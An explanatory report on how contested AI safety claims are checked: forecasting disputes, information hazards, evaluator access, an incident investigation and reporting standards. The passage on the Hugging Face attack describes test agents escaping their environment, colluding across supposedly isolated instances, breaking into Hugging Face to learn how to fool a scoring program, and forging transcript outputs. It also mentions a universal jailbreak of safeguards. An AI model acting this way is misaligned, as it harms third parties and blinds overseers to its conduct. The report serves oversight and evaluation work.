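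They found that the two sides seldom disagree about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, describe today's technology in much the same way, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people will be able to recover from mistakes. In arguments about AI companions, one guest cited measurements showing that chatbots reduce loneliness, while another accepted the measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the benefit that mattered. Better data could in principle settle the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, but not the one about companions.

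This method has weaknesses. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the models supplied, although two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Still, Koçak and colleagues and Rosenberg and colleagues both traced the disagreement mainly to different expectations about the future, even though they used very different methods.

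### Failed debate or weak evidence

These results could mean that debate doesn't work on questions like this, or that it worked but the evidence was too weak to compel agreement.

The pessimistic view has a good deal in its favour. If the evidence is weak, neither 0.12% nor 20% deserves much confidence. Each group had also just met eleven thoughtful people who disagreed with it, so we might expect both to have moved some way towards the other, yet their final estimates were more than 160 times apart. Each side could reply that it had reason to distrust the other's way of reasoning, but that distrust also rests on weak evidence, because nobody has a record of successful 80-year forecasts that could show which way of reasoning works.

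On the other hand, the participants in 2023 mostly exchanged arguments, many of them already public, and few new facts. Some of them did respond to news when it arrived. One concerned participant's estimate fell from 60% to 30% over a few weeks during the project, partly because public attitudes to AI had shifted. That was a larger change than in either group's median.

Weak evidence therefore seems to explain better than a preference for one's own side why the two sides didn't converge, though that preference may help explain why both stayed so confident. A stronger test will come in 2030. If people then revise their estimates roughly as they said they would, the problem in 2023 was a shortage of evidence. If the sceptics see METR report the dangerous abilities and stay at 0.1%, or the concerned see seven quiet years and stay at 25%, their estimates will be much harder to defend.

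Even the results of that test will need careful interpretation, because people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants had often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but shortly afterward policy developments led some of them to lower those estimates. The group also reversed its view of one crux, whether AI would cause two deadly incidents of growing size by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting estimate.

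The samples are another reason for caution. The institute picked the 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the distance between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. It had advertised the tournament in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Most participants in both projects already had settled views and reputations as forecasters or experts. Mill expected free discussion to help calmer bystanders more than the debaters, but neither project measured what an undecided listener would have learned.

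People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die just as they would to a 25% chance. A government choosing a policy might learn more by asking the two groups which precautions they would both support than by waiting for them to agree on a probability.

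## Choosing who may check when full publication is unsafe or refused

Both sides of the extinction dispute argued from public evidence. With many claims about dangerous abilities, only the developer has the evidence, and it may have a good reason not to publish it. It can still show the evidence to a few people who check the claim on everyone else's behalf. The physicists who held back the Yang–Mills proof had this role, although nobody could have used that proof as a weapon.

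### True information that can do harm

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Attackers can directly use some data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Just learning that a weapon is possible can lead someone to start working on it. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous.

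Information hazards complicate the case for open debate, because publicly correcting a mistake also corrects it for attackers. Suppose a newspaper claims a chatbot has written a working recipe for a poison, but a chemist knows the recipe would fail. Publishing her reasons would reassure the public but also tell a poisoner what to change. If she says only that the recipe would fail, readers have to trust her.

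Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that it depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a defence exists and how easily defenders can spread it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the program's maker can fix it and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that their field works the same way. If someone publishes a method for imitating a person's voice, for example, no software update can make people better at recognising a fake phone call.

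### GPT-2

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 was the first large test of holding back an AI model. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. In February 2019 it released only the smallest version, which had 124 million weights. It followed with versions of 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model of 1.5 billion in November.

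Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) report in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that some researchers welcomed the caution, but many prominent ones attacked it. One critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. The charge of futility looked stronger in August, when two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model.

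The delay gave outside researchers time to study the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in August scored 6.72, so the full model, which OpenAI was still withholding, was only slightly better at deceiving people. Another group found that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

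When OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, critics could take this as a sign that the danger had been imaginary. Supporters could reply that the delay had done little harm and had been useful practice for handling more dangerous models. The outcome didn't settle the argument, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought such disagreements came partly from different beliefs about whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon. If they were, it made sense to develop rules for withholding research before anyone needed them.

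### What the UK institute could check

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, revived the accusation of hype. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-based marketing" is probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, could confirm that Mythos was unusually good at hacking by testing it on simulated networks. These tests couldn't confirm that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. Almost all of the flaws were still secret, so the public had to trust Anthropic's account of their number and severity. The public also had to trust Anthropic to keep the model secure, which Transformer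 doubted it could do after a leak that month.

Software flaws need not stay secret, since a developer can publish each one once it is fixed. The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of each secret report on the day it makes the claim. When the report comes out, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the developer hasn't altered the text since.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month. The institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Transformer judged it only slightly worse than Mythos at such attacks. These findings made it less plausible that Anthropic had invented the danger to sell its product. But OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the general public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests from people it had not vetted.

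The institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round those safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing had confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version, so readers had only the company's word that the safeguards now worked. A few more days of testing before the release could have given them independent evidence without revealing anything to attackers.

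### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a computer-security benchmark escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were responsible and announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with a technical report. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a separate investigation the same day. Forlini (2026) compared the two reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

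OpenAI's own report disclosed the most embarrassing facts about the company: it did not learn of the attack for a week, and its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. But Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's report included much more technical evidence.

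The outside investigators added detail about what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

They also corrected the popular explanation that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check. The correction matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying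 to conceal how they got them.

Some agents had also tampered with the evidence by inserting false outputs into the transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. The investigators found false outputs in about 7% of transcripts. These were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

### What the investigators were allowed to see

METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

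The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they now had the vast majority of the relevant activity. If they had published after the first visit, their findings, however honest, would have depended on the transcripts OpenAI had chosen.

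OpenAI had also agreed the questions and dates in advance. The investigators could examine the agents' reasoning, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. METR had wanted independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which might take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement did not cover this either. The two reports therefore do not confirm each other on every point, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

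OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows how a company can influence a report without asking for changes.

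The hacking of an Australian government website was among the incidents that came to light afterwards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer learned of it in August and reported it to the government in September. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI knew the cause, and could publish evidence from those systems without OpenAI's permission. When the victim hasn't noticed an attack, everyone, including any evaluator who might investigate it, depends on the developer to disclose it.

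### Four kinds of checker

Checkers can include government institutes, evaluators whom a company invites for a particular job, embedded evaluators who work inside the company for longer, and regulators with legal power to demand information.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements | Publicly funded, but relies on the company's cooperation | Can report its results, as the UK institute did for GPT-5.5 |
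| Invited evaluator (METR at OpenAI in August) | Records and staff interviews for agreed questions | Took no payment, but needs to be invited again | Publishes after the company removes confidential material |
| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic since October) | Offices, company computers and internal tools | The company chooses the evaluator | Company has no veto but can remove specified kinds of information |
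| Regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand | The company can't choose who asks | Often keeps company documents confidential |

Government institutes can find serious problems even without employee-level access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI had an obvious reason to welcome help that made its product safer, but a company has less reason to welcome an institute that wants to delay a release.

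Regulators don't need a company's permission to investigate it. The American Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and California has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, California's attorney general says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, but a court can order a company to produce records that would help to test it. The agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. One reader, commenting on an online copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that investigators of AI incidents should have the same access as the American agency that investigates air crashes, and that the law should require this if companies refuse.

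### A few insiders or many outsiders

Three researchers with the transcripts could find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a thousand experts with only the company's July announcement could not. This is the main argument for privileged checkers. It is strongest where the evidence is secret and hard to interpret, and weaker for the safeguards on a public product, which anyone can try to break.

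The usual reply is that companies can capture or silence a small group of evaluators. The companies choose the evaluators, sometimes pay them, and decide whether to invite them back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the balance of power "lopsided".

A hypothetical example shows how capture could harm buyers. Suppose an evaluator examines twenty models, five of which have a serious hidden fault, and finds four of the five. If it reports honestly, sixteen models get a clean report and one of those is faulty, or about 6%. If companies persuade it to soften two of the four bad reports, eighteen models look clean and three of those are faulty, or about 17%. Buyers would face a 25% risk without an evaluator, so even the half-captured one gives them useful information. But buyers who think it is fully independent will treat a 17% risk as a 6% risk, and may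 take chances they would have avoided if nobody had checked.

The right to describe what a company has removed partly protects against silencing, because readers at least learn that evidence was removed. They still can't tell whether the company removed it to protect the public, its trade secrets or its reputation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of both arguments. METR spent about eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the newest model made them about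 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders could not have produced this estimate, because it depended on results from unreleased models. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Access to those results therefore corrected an underestimate among experts who had followed the public evidence closely.

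METR's readers saw less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR used its right to disclose this. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both are plausible reasons to withhold details, so outsiders can't tell which one led to any particular cut.

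METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but it did not simply repeat the company's view. METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Other evaluators could examine the same records, without making them public, and say whether they agree. That would guard against one team's mistakes better than asking readers to trust METR more.

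### What the September pledges have produced

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". METR's study of Anthropic's research speed had begun well before these pledges, as McCandlish pointed out, so it did not result from them.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

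In October Anthropic gave METR much better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute any redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, still needs the company's approval to publish.

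Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out at length, are narrower:

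- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
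- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The studies are useful, and the company allowed them voluntarily, but they do not give assessors employee-like access.

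Conversations with staff matter because evaluators who don't know what to look for can search the records for months without finding it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid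 to speak to third parties. If he is right, better formal terms would not be enough for evaluators to know the company as well as an employee does.

Apollo has said it will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. Readers will be able to compare those lists with the access Altman promised in September.

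## Publishing a result so that others can find its errors

Anyone who publishes a result about AI decides how easy it will be to refute. Suppose that a laboratory has built a model that repairs faults in hospital software and wants to announce, "Our model matches expert programmers." In its test, the model tried 40 faults, a few programmers tried another 40, and each side repaired 30. Nobody could prove this announcement wrong, because if a critic got a worse result, the laboratory could say that the critic had picked the wrong faults, an old version of the model or unusually good programmers.

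STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, is the most detailed guide to writing up such a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, then set out 28 criteria for a report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The score covers only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for an honest description of a badly flawed test. Most of the criteria would work equally well for reports on tests of hospital software.

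### State the claim so that it could fail

The laboratory first has to say what "matches" means. It could decide that the model matches the programmers if its success rate is less than 5 percentage points below theirs. A critic could then refute the claim by finding a gap of 5 points or more.

McCaslin and colleagues want developers who test a model for a dangerous ability to state which scores would show that the model has it or lacks it, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In their example, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy test of laboratory knowledge. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help, while a higher score only means that the developer should run harder tests.

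A precise claim can put an honest laboratory at a disadvantage. A rival that calls its model "expert-level" gets a better headline and will never have to withdraw the phrase, because it is too vague to disprove. A developer can also aim to stay just below a threshold for danger, so it is better for an outsider to choose the threshold.

### Record the plan, then report every run

Before the test, the laboratory should give a dated plan to someone outside the laboratory. The plan should include the 5-point margin, the number of faults, who will judge the repairs and how the laboratory will calculate the result. Without a plan, even honest researchers can settle on whichever margin their result meets.

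The best evidence that publishing this way helps comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only two did. Other practices may have changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

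The laboratory should also report the runs that went badly, since readers can't account for results they don't know about. If it tried three harnesses on 200 practice faults and they repaired 61%, 68% and 75% of them, it should publish all three figures.

Planning takes time, and a laboratory may have only days between finishing a model and selling it. A plan can also turn out to be bad, and the laboratory may then depart from it as long as it says so. If the plan would alert rivals to a new product, the laboratory can first publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, then release the text with the results. A list of failed attempts may save rivals some work, but success rates alone reveal little.

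### Say exactly what was compared

Readers need to know the version of the model, the harness, the number of attempts, the date and the precise form of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much the form can matter. In one benchmark, models look for mistakes in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which a model picks the one right answer, and its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. The benchmark's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader of its report would still have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

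The report also has to describe the people the model is compared with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had, so this comparison isn't entirely fair either.

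Companies may regard a harness as a trade secret. They can still list its tools and time limits without publishing the prompts, though outsiders then can't repeat the test exactly.

### Give the interval

If each side repairs 30 of 40 faults, the margin of error on the difference between them is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40), or about 0.19. The model could therefore be 19 percentage points worse than the programmers or 19 points better, so equal scores in such a small test are very weak evidence that they perform equally well.

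Suppose that the model and the programmers really are equally good, and both repair 75% of faults. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a match within 5 points, the laboratory needs this many faults on each side:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,176

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the four-in-five chance. The laboratory collects 2,400 faults and divides them at random between the model and the programmers. (Giving both sides the same faults would take fewer of them, but the arithmetic is longer.) It can now publish a much better announcement:

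> Between 5 and 30 October 2026, version 2.1 of our model repaired 888 of 1,200 faults (74%), using harness 1.4 and one attempt per fault. Sixty programmers with at least five years' experience of hospital software repaired 900 of another 1,200 (75%). Each programmer had 20 faults, with two hours for each. The difference is −1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +2.5. In our plan, dated 1 September, we said we would claim a match only if the whole interval was above −5. All the faults were discovered after the model's training ended. The model did worse on practice faults with two other harnesses.

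At $100 an hour, the programmers' time could cost up to $240,000. A university group that can't afford this can still publish the test with 40 faults a side, provided it gives the 19-point margin and doesn't claim a match.

Newspapers will often leave out the uncertainty interval. The interval also covers only sampling error, so readers can't learn from it that the judges accepted bad repairs or that the model had seen the answers.

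### Release what is safe to release

The laboratory publishes all 2,400 results, with a code number in place of each programmer's name. A statistician who has never heard of the laboratory downloads them and finds a mistake. The interval was calculated as if the programmers' 1,200 attempts were independent, but only sixty people made them, and some of those people were much better than others. Twenty attempts by one person reveal less about programmers in general than one attempt each by twenty people.

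The usual correction multiplies the variance of the programmers' average by 1 + (20 − 1) × *r*, where *r* measures how similar one person's results are to each other. Here *r* is 0.05, so the variance nearly doubles, and the interval becomes −5.2 to +3.2. The laboratory therefore can't claim a match under its own rule, though the test doesn't show that the model is worse than the programmers either. The statistician couldn't have discovered this from the two percentages without the rule and the individual results.

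Some material should stay private, such as faults that hospitals haven't repaired yet, because intruders could use them. To avoid data contamination, the laboratory might release only a random sample of the repaired faults and keep the rest for future tests. For weapons-related tests, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print its confirmation in the report. They still want the report to include one sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out.

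### Take objections, and correct the claim where people read it

In its announcement, the laboratory should name a person or address for objections and say how soon it will answer. Critics also need to know that they won't be punished for looking for errors. Many companies' terms of use forbid the probing that a safety test requires, and a tester who breaks those terms may lose an account or face legal action.

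*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies voluntarily commit not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the established rules for reporting security flaws, and not to close those researchers' accounts. It adds that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to pass reports on to other developers, since a trick that works on one model often works on several.

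These proposals borrow from software security, where companies have invited and paid for reports of flaws for years. It is harder to tell a researcher from an attacker when both are asking a chatbot about poisons, and someone planning harm could claim to be testing. A public address for reports will also attract many worthless complaints, though requiring enough detail to reproduce the problem would remove a lot of them.

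Once the statistician's objection proves right, the laboratory should change the first sentence of the original announcement to "Our test did not show that the model matches expert programmers." It should keep the old text below, with dates, and send the correction to every newspaper and social media account that received the claim. Lawyers may advise against a prominent correction because customers could use it in court, and a company that corrects itself can look less reliable than one that nobody has checked. These are real risks, and a good reason to get the statistician's opinion before the announcement.

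### What the law makes developers publish

STREAM is voluntary, but the largest developers now have some legal duties to publish. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must publish a report on each new model, and large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Members of the public can also report incidents, but according to CalMatters' summary of the bill, they can't use public-records requests to read the reports.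 According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators softened the bill by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, making developers' assessments of models used only internally confidential, and exempting false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that developers may redact what they publish but must keep the full text for five years, which would let an investigator check later what they removed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks. Illinois will also require independent audits from the start of 2027.

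Congress could still override these laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that a federal bill is being redrafted to replace only state laws that are less strict.

In the European Union, officials receive more of the information than the public does. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says that signatories must give technical documents to the AI Office, or to companies building on their models, generally within 14 days of a request. The public is entitled to a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the code, signatories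 with the most advanced models also publish a summary of their safety reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Neither American law requires a developer to record a test plan in advance or publish every run. A large developer could comply with both and still announce that its model "matches expert programmers" based on a test of 40 faults. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone is not enough. In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which set up a framework for independent audits and a register of auditors.

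It is too early to say whether any of these laws has made published claims more accurate. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) value the law mainly as a source of evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

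Reed and colleagues provided a baseline for measuring progress by using STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. STREAM has 23 items, counting alternative criteria once. At least one report met each of 16 items in part or in full, but no report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question or stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. All three graders had helped write STREAM, though they let the companies comment on the grades. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades can't show whether it works. People who didn't help write STREAM could now grade the 2026 reports in the same way, and the 2027 reports once the New York law is in force.
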